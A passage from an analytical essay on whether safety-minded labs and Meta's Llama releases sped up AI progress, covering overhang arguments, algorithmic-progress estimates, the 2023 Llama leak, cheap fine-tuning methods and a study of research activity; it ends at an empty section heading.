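Christiano had another argument, about overhangs, that applies to scaling as well as to RLHF. An overhang is unused potential, such as enough chips to train a far better model than anyone has yet tried to build. When somebody uses it, AI improves abruptly. Had researchers avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and then "faster and more abrupt". He made the same argument about spending, saying he would rather the first training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that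 starts from a low level of spending can increase it very quickly. Using up the easy gains early leaves fewer for the dangerous period. He also expected most useful safety research to happen close to that period, when researchers can study the failures they worry about in real systems, so losing a week in 2018 mattered little.

According to this defence, the labs brought early milestones forward but moved later ones much less. Christiano thought this effect would cancel most of the benefit of going slowly.

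Ngo starts his reply from the ordinary assumption that work done earlier lets people do more later. AI progress also speeds up further AI progress, as Christiano had argued elsewhere, so an early push should compound. An overhang can reverse this only if some other input is scarce and can't be sped up. Ngo objects that safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up nearly every input, including algorithms, investment, public awareness and visas for researchers, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps".

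Chips were the most likely scarce input. Ngo remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger of a compute overhang. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of compute he had described as a danger. Many safety researchers now also take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. If it can, hardware would not limit progress in the way the defence assumed.

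The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, replied to Ngo in the comments. He agreed that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect", and that alignment research had often made AI more valuable and so attracted investment. But he thought Christiano's other reasons had held up well, and that Ngo had assumed, without showing it, that the safety benefits were near zero. The two largely agree that the work sped up AI, but disagree about whether it was worth doing.

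The overhang defence is strongest for discoveries like Chinchilla's, which anyone training at that scale would have had reason to look for. It is weaker for GPT-3, because showing that scaling works leads other organisations to commit more money and talent, and there is little sign that they later committed less to make up for it.

### Which inventions account for the progress

Researchers who study AI progress try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They measure a new method's gain as the factor by which it reduces the operations needed to match an old method's results. An influential 2024 estimate put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, or nearly threefold a year.

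Estimates for recent years are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale and estimated about sixfold a year. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gave a best guess of tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated 16 to 60 by tracking how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute. A critic replied on the LessWrong version that this result depended mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, both widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Including such models makes later progress look faster because they are easy to match with less compute.

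Gundlach and colleagues studied where the gains up to 2023 came from. They trained small models with and without particular inventions, measured the difference, and extrapolated to 2023 budgets. They could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the shares below use logarithms.

| Change | Source | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer replaces the older LSTM design | Google, 2017 | 352× | 72% |
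| Chinchilla's balance replaces OpenAI's | DeepMind, 2022 | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | Various | 2.6× | 12% |

By this measure, Google's own researchers made the most important invention, without help from the safety-motivated labs. DeepMind's contribution is a distant second, and much of it corrected OpenAI's mistake.

But the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the same study, it was worth a factor of about 8 in very small models, 77 at the budgets of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. Most of the benefit was available only once someone paid for larger models, and OpenAI did so first. Google's invention and OpenAI's spending each made the other more valuable, so Google's large share doesn't show that OpenAI's effect on the frontier was small.

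The study has serious gaps. Its largest models had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI objects that its conclusions extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of compute. It also didn't test training data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the recent gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough check. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, and seven years later a small open project called nanochat matched it for $73. The essay attributes that 600-fold saving to better data (8×), cheaper hardware (6×), better learning methods (5×) and better use of the chips (2.5×). These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they suggest that much of the saving came from careful engineering by many people.

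RLHF hardly appears in any of these estimates, because it makes a model more useful without reducing the compute needed to train it to a given error. The Gundlach study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the best available model's score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1 came out, so the timing matches only loosely. Even so, this is the clearest case since GPT-3 of a safety-motivated lab changing the pace of progress across the whole frontier.

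### Anthropic at the frontier in 2026

Anthropic was slower to benefit from reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025, and have since overtaken OpenAI's. On this reading, the two labs went through the same speed-up at different times, and Anthropic's may also have come from the shift towards reasoning.

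The surge was most visible in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The writer Benjamin Todd was more cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Anthropic had been behind on the same index and might just have caught up, and because the model's price suggested it was about five times larger than its predecessor. Only the part of the jump that went beyond OpenAI's and Google's best models can count as frontier acceleration.

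Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. McCandlish, his co-author on the scaling laws and also now at Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that this is less than outsiders had generally assumed, and that an unreleased model from November scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If the gains come mostly from methods, and the methods are Anthropic's own, a competitor can't reproduce them just by buying more chips, which would make a larger counterfactual effect more plausible than if Anthropic had only outspent its rivals.

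Some of those methods now come from AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments. On either estimate, a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner, so a lead that would once have faded may now grow.

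Outsiders can't check much of what these labs added to frontier research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". In 2020, by contrast, Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei published their scaling laws for anyone to use.

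## What the Llama releases made available and to whom

Meta's researchers built the first Llama models using other labs' published work, including DeepMind's research on scaling and design changes from GPT-3, Google's PaLM and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. DeepMind and Google already had models about as capable but kept them in-house, while Meta gave outsiders Llama's trained weights. In *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) hoped that releasing them would "accelerate the development of large language models".

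### The leak of March 2023

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out a non-commercial licence and promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, industrial research laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Meta sent a download link to anyone it approved.

On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people copy files from one another's computers, so no single company can switch it off. Three days later, a machine-learning researcher who goes by shawwn online told The Verge that the torrent was slow, but that whoever made it had accidentally included the download link Meta had sent them, which still worked. He publicised the link, which let people download Llama quickly from Meta's servers, but Meta disabled it within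 two hours. That same night he copied the files to a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people used his copy, but he had no count.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, quoted in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also filed takedown requests against online copies, but these could not remove copies already on people's own machines. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

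In June two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They called the protections around the release "seemingly minimal", argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, and asked what risk assessment it had done beforehand. They granted that open models can help researchers find flaws and can keep a few companies from dominating the field, but thought that companies could update and control centralised models more effectively.

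To illustrate the danger, the senators asked ChatGPT and Llama for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and begging for money. ChatGPT refused and Llama complied. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama was a base model, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. Still, if Meta had trained Llama to refuse, people who could retrain it would soon have undone that.

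### From Llama 2 to Muse

Six weeks after the letter, Meta released the next version to almost everyone.

| Release | Date | Largest model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 65 billion weights | Approved researchers; after the leak, anyone willing to ignore the licence |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | Anyone, for most commercial uses |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | Anyone, for most commercial uses |
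| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 400 billion | Most people, with restrictions in the EU |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | – | Nobody outside Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | Anyone |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | Anyone, with limits on commercial use |

Llama 2's licence required only companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which in practice meant Meta's largest rivals. Meta also published chat versions trained with RLHF, so people who wanted an assistant no longer had to make their own from a base model.

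Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens), which matches Epoch AI's figure and is some 70 times the compute used for the largest Llama 1. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, took as much compute, though that estimate is much less certain. Training at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. On standard tests, Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier.

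Few individuals could run the 405-billion-weight model, though. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight 80 GB chips. It mainly benefited companies, universities and the hosting services that rented it out. Meta had also changed the licence to let users train other models on Llama's output, so people could use the large model to improve small ones.

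Llama 4 uses only part of its network for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Maverick, the largest version Meta released, has 400 billion weights but uses 17 billion for each token. Meta announced a larger model, Behemoth, but did not release its weights.

Meta then stopped releasing open models for more than a year. Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026, was proprietary. In August, Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg promised more open models in an accompanying essay. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that Meta had trained it on data generated by the Muse Spark models, a technique called distillation. In Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer beat two open-weight models of similar size, from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

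In October Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. The model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion for each token and fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta limits the claim in that title to US models, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Meta has also not always given its models away, since in the spring and summer of 2026 it kept the weights of its best model private, much as OpenAI does.

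### Small models trained on a lot of text

Llama 1 was technically unusual because Meta designed it to need little compute to run. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, about 20 tokens of text per weight, gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that this leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations once, but using it takes roughly 2*N* operations for every token it reads or writes. If enough people will use a model, it makes sense to train a smaller one on more than 20 tokens per weight. Touvron and colleagues reported that DeepMind's work recommended 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion weights, but that their own model of 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion.

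| Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Training operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² | 82,432 |
| 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,168 |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 530,432 |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,022,362 |

(The chips were Nvidia A100s, then among the best available.)

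The largest model follows DeepMind's rule almost exactly, but Meta trained the small ones on far more tokens per weight than the rule recommends. For the compute Meta used on the smallest, the rule recommends a model of about 18 billion weights trained on 370 billion tokens. That model would probably have been somewhat better, but it would have taken 2.7 times as much compute to run. In 2024 Meta went much further and trained a model of 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight.

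Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*. Training Llama's 13-billion-weight model took a quarter as many. That model has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3 and could run on a single chip, yet it did better on most of the tests that Touvron and colleagues ran. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 46.9 per cent to GPT-3's 43.9.

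But GPT-3 was almost three years old when Llama leaked, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days later, on 14 March 2023. Training the largest Llama took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations (6 × 65 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 38 times as much, though it rates this estimate as low-precision. The largest Llama scored 63.4 per cent on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4. Chinchilla and PaLM, both from the spring of 2022, had scored 67.5 and 69.3. Other developers already had models that could do practically anything Llama 1 could, so its direct effect on the pace of the frontier was close to zero. Any larger effect had to come from what other people did with it.

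How much Llama contributed to the spread of AI depends on which weights people could already get. BLOOM, from an international research project, had 176 billion weights and had been free to download since July 2022, so shawwn was wrong to say in his interview that the largest public language model before Llama had 20 billion. But size was a poor guide to quality, and Touvron and colleagues considered none of the earlier open models competitive with Chinchilla. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

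The strongest rival on MMLU was Google's Flan-T5-XXL, which anyone could download and use commercially from late 2022. It had only 11 billion weights but scored 55.1 per cent, more than Llama's 13-billion model. Google had fine-tuned it on a large collection of question-and-answer tasks, which suits a test like MMLU. When Meta briefly fine-tuned its largest Llama on similar material, its score rose to 68.9 per cent. The best score available to outsiders therefore rose by about 14 points, which is a big gain but much smaller than you would infer from comparing Llama with GPT-NeoX-20B.

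Meta also published how it had made the models. The paper lists the sources of the training text, all of them public, and their proportions. shawwn had compiled one of these sources, a large collection of books called Books3, while helping to start EleutherAI. Even if nobody had leaked the weights, another developer with enough chips could have trained a similar model without repeating Meta's experiments.

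### Running Llama on a laptop

A week after the leak, on 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs Llama on a MacBook without a separate graphics card. It uses quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. It reduces each weight from the 16 bits in Meta's files to four, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model from about 13.5 GB to 4 GB.

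Gerganov wrote in the notes that came with *llama.cpp* (2023) that he had "hacked" the code together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. The text it generated started well but usually deteriorated after 30 or 40 tokens. His sample run produced about 18 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Willison (2023) wrote that he had expected to wait a few more years to run a model of GPT-3's class on his own hardware. On 11 March he ran the 13-billion-parameter Llama on his laptop. Somebody ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, the next day, and on a phone the day after. Both were mostly stunts, since the Raspberry Pi took ten seconds to produce each token and the phone took 26.

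GPT-3's weights would take up 350 GB at two bytes each, while Llama's 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 GB, or just under 8 GB after quantisation, a total reduction of about 44-fold. Meta's decision to train a small model on a lot of text accounts for a factor of 13, and quantisation, which other researchers had already used to run language models, accounts for a little over 3. This comparison assumes that quantisation does not make the small model perform worse. Willison had not yet seen a robust test of this when he wrote *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023).

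### What it cost to make an assistant

People who wanted a chatbot still had to fine-tune Llama, and many early users thought the base model was bad. shawwn found that this was partly because the settings in Meta's software did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself, and he fixed them. He guessed that a research group would turn Llama into something like ChatGPT within a year or so.

On 13 March 2023, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a fine-tune of the smallest Llama. The group started with 175 requests and answers that people had written, and used an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same style. This cost less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. When the five student authors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI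 model's 89 times. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that a university group on a small budget had lacked a strong base model and good examples to train it on, and that Llama had solved the first problem.

The group acknowledged that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher model did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, when the capital is Dodoma. The group later took down its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

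At the end of March a team mostly from American universities released Vicuna. They fine-tuned Llama's 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight A100s. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), it cost about $300, down from roughly $1,000, because the team rented spare capacity that the cloud company could take back at any moment. In an evaluation the team called "fun and non-scientific", GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total score was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45 per cent of the questions.

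Both groups worked with the smaller models. Fine-tuning all 65 billion weights of the largest model in the usual way takes more than 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per weight, because the computer stores each weight along with its next adjustment and two running averages. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) cut the memory needed to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card.

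They did so by combining quantisation with an existing technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). First they rounded the weights to four bits, choosing the 16 permitted values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that a trained model's weights usually follow. Then they froze the rounded weights and trained a small addition to them. Where the original model multiplies its input *X* by a grid of weights *W*, the new one computes

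output = *XW* + *sXL*₁*L*₂

where *s* is a fixed number and training changes only *L*₁ and *L*₂. In the smallest Llama, a typical *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it holds 16.8 million numbers. If *L*₁ has 8 columns and *L*₂ has 8 rows, they hold about 65,500 numbers between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. The computer needs to store adjustments and averages only for those. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the memory needed to tune the smallest Llama in this way at about 12 GB, which many gaming computers have.

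Dettmers and colleagues used the method to make a chatbot called Guanaco. The largest version took 24 hours to train on one card, and a version half that size took less than 12 hours on a consumer card. They found that the quality of the training examples mattered far more than the number. About 9,000 conversations written by volunteers made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a collection of standard tasks.

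| Fine-tune | Starting model | Fine-tuning | Training the base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 24 chip-hours | 82,432 chip-hours | 1 to 3,400 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 192 | 135,168 | 1 to 700 |
| Guanaco | 65 billion | 24, on a weaker chip | 1,022,362 | 1 to 43,000 |

The final training run cost about $165,000 for the smallest Llama and $2 million for the largest, at shawwn's estimate of $2 an hour to rent an A100. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole family occupied 2,048 chips for about five months, which comes to roughly $15 million at the same price, four times as much as the four final runs combined. These figures exclude salaries. Someone who made a fine-tune for a few hundred dollars was making a small addition to a model that had cost Meta millions.

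The releases therefore lowered costs by very different amounts for different activities. A fairly capable model could now run on a laptop instead of a server, and a student could afford to adapt one. Training a competitive base model from scratch cost almost as much as before, apart from what a developer could save by following Meta's published recipe, and anyone who wanted to build a better model than Llama still needed thousands of chips.

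### Did the fine-tunes match ChatGPT?

In the spring of 2023, many people concluded from Alpaca and Vicuna that the leading labs were about to lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They made their own imitations of ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-2 and the two smaller Llamas on up to 150 million tokens of its output. They then hired about 70 people online to compare answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written them.

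The workers rated around 70 per cent of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and exam questions, the imitations did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes did worse. Training them on more of ChatGPT's output didn't help. The imitations had learned to sound confident and organise their answers well. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation both explained a technical method with an introduction, a neat list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation's was completely wrong, but a rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the difference.

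Narrow imitation worked much better. When the group trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in one test, the model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Meta's brief fine-tune of the largest Llama probably improved its MMLU score so much for the same reason, since the training examples included tasks that resembled the exam.

Guanaco's results show how misleading the popular comparisons were. With GPT-4 as the judge, it reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score on the 80 questions from Vicuna's evaluation. Dettmers and colleagues also ran a tournament on the same questions and calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. Guanaco scored 1,022, slightly ahead of ChatGPT's 966, but GPT-4 scored 1,348. The 326-point gap between GPT-4 and Guanaco means GPT-4 should win about 87 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was judging its own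 answers, and may have favoured them. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

Gudibande and colleagues found that moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models. They tested no model larger than 13 billion weights, so they could not show how a much stronger base model would respond to imitation data. Their finding makes Meta's role more important in one way, since Meta had supplied the part that fine-tuning could not replace, but it also limits what the first release could achieve. The thousands of people who experimented with Llama 1 in 2023 could make it more pleasant to use and teach it particular skills. Inexpensive training on imitation data did not bring it close to the frontier, and they had to wait for Meta or somebody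 else to train a better base model.

### Downloads, derivatives and citations

Many people downloaded the Llama models and built on them. Meta announced in August 2024 that downloads were approaching 350 million, and Zuckerberg announced in March 2025 that they had passed a billion. In December 2024, Meta counted more than 85,000 derivatives, or models made from a Llama model, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Other researchers have cited the original Llama paper more than 10,000 times. Epoch AI considers 1,000 citations enough to make a model notable.

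These figures count downloads, not people or organisations. Automated systems often download a model again each time they start, so one company can account for thousands of downloads, but a hosting service can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. The totals also combine models of every size, so someone trying a small model on a laptop counts as much as a company building a product on the largest one. They exclude copies from the torrent.

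Counts of derivatives have similar problems. Dettmers and colleagues alone trained more than 1,000 models for their QLoRA study. Many entries on Hugging Face are the same model at different levels of quantisation, or fine-tunes that hardly anyone has used. The total doesn't separate these from the few derivatives that mattered a great deal, including some by Chinese developers.

Citations show that researchers noticed the paper, but not whether their work required the weights or only mentioned Llama in a list of well-known models. Researchers' public code gives a better idea of how they used Llama.

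The figures are good evidence that Llama contributed to the spread of AI, but weak evidence of how much faster AI spread because of it. To convert a billion downloads into months of speedup, we would need to know how many users would otherwise have picked another open-weight model, and how good that model would have been. Llama's popularity may even make its effect look larger than it was, because people tend to settle on one family of models once most software supports it.

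### The leak compared with the deliberate releases

The leak and the later releases reached different people. Approved researchers gained little from the leak, because Meta was already sending them the weights. The best-known early fine-tunes came from the kind of university groups that Meta's rules favoured. Taori and colleagues thanked Meta for releasing Llama and asked it for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. They might well have made Alpaca without the leak, though fewer people could have used it.

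The leak did much more for hobbyists and independent programmers. Its longest-lasting product may be Gerganov's program llama.cpp rather than any model. In his notes, Gerganov told users to obtain Llama's weights but didn't mention how, and many of his first users probably had them without permission. The program later supported many other models, and Meta lists it among those that can run Muse Spark Open. Willison later wrote that it was "hard to overstate" Gerganov's impact on running models at home. But Gerganov had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, so he might have written something like llama.cpp for the next suitable language model if Llama hadn't leaked.

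Companies had good reason to avoid the leaked weights, since using them in a product would have broken Meta's licence. Willison predicted in March 2023 that unless Meta relaxed the terms, Llama would demonstrate what was possible but people wouldn't build on it. Meta relaxed them on 18 July. Nearly all the commercial use of Llama came after that, and so did the chat versions and the models large enough to compare with GPT-4.

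Meta would probably have released Llama 2 on the same day without the leak, in which case the leak gave the public access to a Llama model only four and a half months early. Meta had shared the weights of an earlier language model, OPT, in 2022, and Touvron and colleagues were already planning to release larger models when they published the first Llama models. But Meta also saw how quickly people outside the company improved its model at no cost to Meta, and in June the senators cited LeCun as saying that open models were key to Meta's commercial success. If the response to the leak helped persuade Meta to allow commercial use, whoever posted the torrent was also partly responsible for the effects of Llama 2.

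## Whether wide access to weights speeds research

Llama 1 was too far behind the best models to move the frontier itself, so any effect it had there depended on what other people did with the weights. The case for a large effect rests on four claims:

1. Free weights let more people experiment on a capable model.
2. Some of their experiments produce methods that also work on other models.
3. Frontier labs adopt those methods.
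4. The labs would otherwise have found them later, or never.

If all four claims are true, diffusion speeds up progress at the frontier. People who make this argument often leave out the last claim, but if it is false, the labs save no time.

### Did researchers do more after Llama?

The most direct attempt to measure whether wide access to weights speeds research is *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), by an economist at Bocconi University. Habibi asked whether Llama merely replaced older open models or led to more research. Replacement would give the field a one-off jump, which Ord calls an advancement, but additional research could make the field grow faster, which he calls a speed-up.

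Habibi used activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. He started with more than 108,000 AI papers from 2019 onwards that had official code there, selected those about large language models, and identified who had worked on their code. That gave him about 6,400 researchers, not counting Meta's employees. He compared them with about 4,800 people who had worked on 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the Go programming language and the Godot game engine.

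For each person and week he calculated

change = (contributions that week − usual contributions) / usual contributions

where "usual" means the person's weekly average before Llama's release, and a contribution is typically a saved change to some code. He then compared how much the two groups had changed. If the researchers' activity rises by 130 per cent and the other programmers' by 10, the estimated effect is 120 per cent.

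The study covers 21 weeks in early 2023. The researchers' activity dropped in the week after Meta announced Llama, and Habibi thinks this was because they were trying out the new model. Their activity then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off.

| Comparison | Estimated rise |
|---|---|
| All researchers, 21 weeks | 120% |
| The same, allowing for earlier trends | 134% |
| Academics only, 21 weeks | 135% |
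| Industry only, 21 weeks | 89% |
| All researchers, up to the day before GPT-4 | 34% |
| The same, allowing for earlier trends | 62% |

Habibi sums this up as a rise of 40 to 140 per cent. This probably overstates how much extra work Llama caused.

One reason is that Habibi averages percentages. Someone who made one contribution in the eight weeks before the release and one a week afterwards shows a rise of 700 per cent, and gets the same weight as someone who makes 50 a week. Habibi also compared plain counts and found a rise of 0.78 contributions per person per week. A second method, designed for counts, gave 1.133. If that figure is a ratio, as the size of its standard error suggests, the researchers' total activity rose by only about 13 per cent. Habibi prefers percentages because very active users dominate the plain counts, but the pace of a field arguably depends on total work.

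The way the study chose its researchers is a more serious problem. Habibi collected the papers in January 2024, so they include many written after Llama came out. Someone who started a first language-model project in April 2023 and published it that autumn is in the sample because of work done after the release. Such people would have become more active that spring even if Llama had never existed, and nothing similar applies to the programmers in the comparison group. Habibi tried two other ways of deciding which papers were about language models and got 140 and 124 per cent, but neither changed the range of dates. A better test would include only people who had published on language models before 24 February 2023. The bias almost certainly inflates the result, though nobody can tell by how much without rerunning the study.

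The researchers' activity was already rising faster than the other group's before Llama, but adjusting for that trend didn't reduce the estimate. GPT-4 also came out 18 days after Meta's announcement, so Habibi repeated the analysis on daily data that ended the day before GPT-4's release. This gave the 34 and 62 per cent in the table. He left out the first week, so these figures rest on just eleven days, starting on the day Llama leaked.

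Habibi thinks this estimate is smaller because Llama's effect had not yet fully appeared. But a rise of a third or more within days of the leak is also a reason to suspect another cause, such as ChatGPT, which was then three months old. OpenAI had opened the model behind it to programmers on 1 March. In Habibi's favour, the daily figures show no jump after GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 probably doesn't explain the longer trend.

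Habibi found a clear rise in academics' activity when counting only changes to public code, but the estimate for people in industry was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Frontier labs can learn only from work they can see, so any benefit to them from this extra activity probably came mainly through universities.

Habibi acknowledges most of these limits. He had no data on who used Llama, and says he wanted to show that releasing a model can stimulate research, not to measure Llama's exact effect. Much of the research in 2023 did not require access to weights. *Position: Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 6,198 papers that mention any of 201 influential language models, and found that closed models had attracted more scientific interest than open ones since 2022. Work on open models grew quickly after 2023, mostly through fine-tuning. Llama probably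 led to more experiments, but there is no reliable estimate of how many.

### Methods that people developed on Llama

Some of these experiments produced methods that lasted. The best-documented ones let a model read longer texts than it saw in training.

A language model has to keep track of the order of its tokens. Llama does this by treating the numbers that represent a token as pairs, and turning each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle that depends on the token's position:

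angle = position × speed

Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. The model compares two tokens using only the difference between their angles, which reflects how far apart the tokens are. Meta trained Llama 2 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. In a longer text, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

In 2023 researchers at Meta and a programmer known online as kaiokendev independently found the same simple remedy. To make the text *s* times longer, they divided every position by *s*, which kept the angles within the range used in the original training, and then briefly trained the model on the rescaled positions. But this also puts neighbouring tokens closer together, and the output got worse beyond about eight times the original length, even after more training.

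Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, posting online as bloc97 and emozilla, improved on this. Peng proposed squeezing the slow pairs more than the fast ones, which the model uses to tell nearby tokens apart. On Reddit, Quesnelle described a version that adjusts *s* as the text grows and needs no further training.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) combined and refined these ideas. For Llama models, it left alone any pair that makes more than 32 full turns within the original length, fully squeezed any that makes less than one turn, and blended the two approaches for pairs in between. It also made the model concentrate its attention slightly more. With 600 short training steps, it extended two Llama 2 models from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000. The method needed a tenth as many training tokens as earlier ones.

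Peng and colleagues' method changes how the model works internally, so nobody could have developed it through a paid service. They chose its settings by testing all four sizes of Llama 1. But they note that the method also applies to EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, which handles positions in the same way, so they could have developed something similar without Llama, though on a weaker model.

At each step, a model divides its attention among the earlier tokens. The shares have to add up to one even when none of those tokens is relevant, so models learn to put the surplus on the first few, which researchers call attention sinks. In 2023, a team from MIT, Meta and elsewhere showed on Llama 2 and other open models that deleting these first tokens to save memory in a long conversation ruined the output, and that keeping just four of them prevented this.

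QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning a large model on a single graphics card, also came out of work on Llama. But QLoRA extends LoRA, which Microsoft had developed two years earlier and tested on GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never published. A company with private access to a model can make this kind of discovery too.

### Did frontier labs adopt them?

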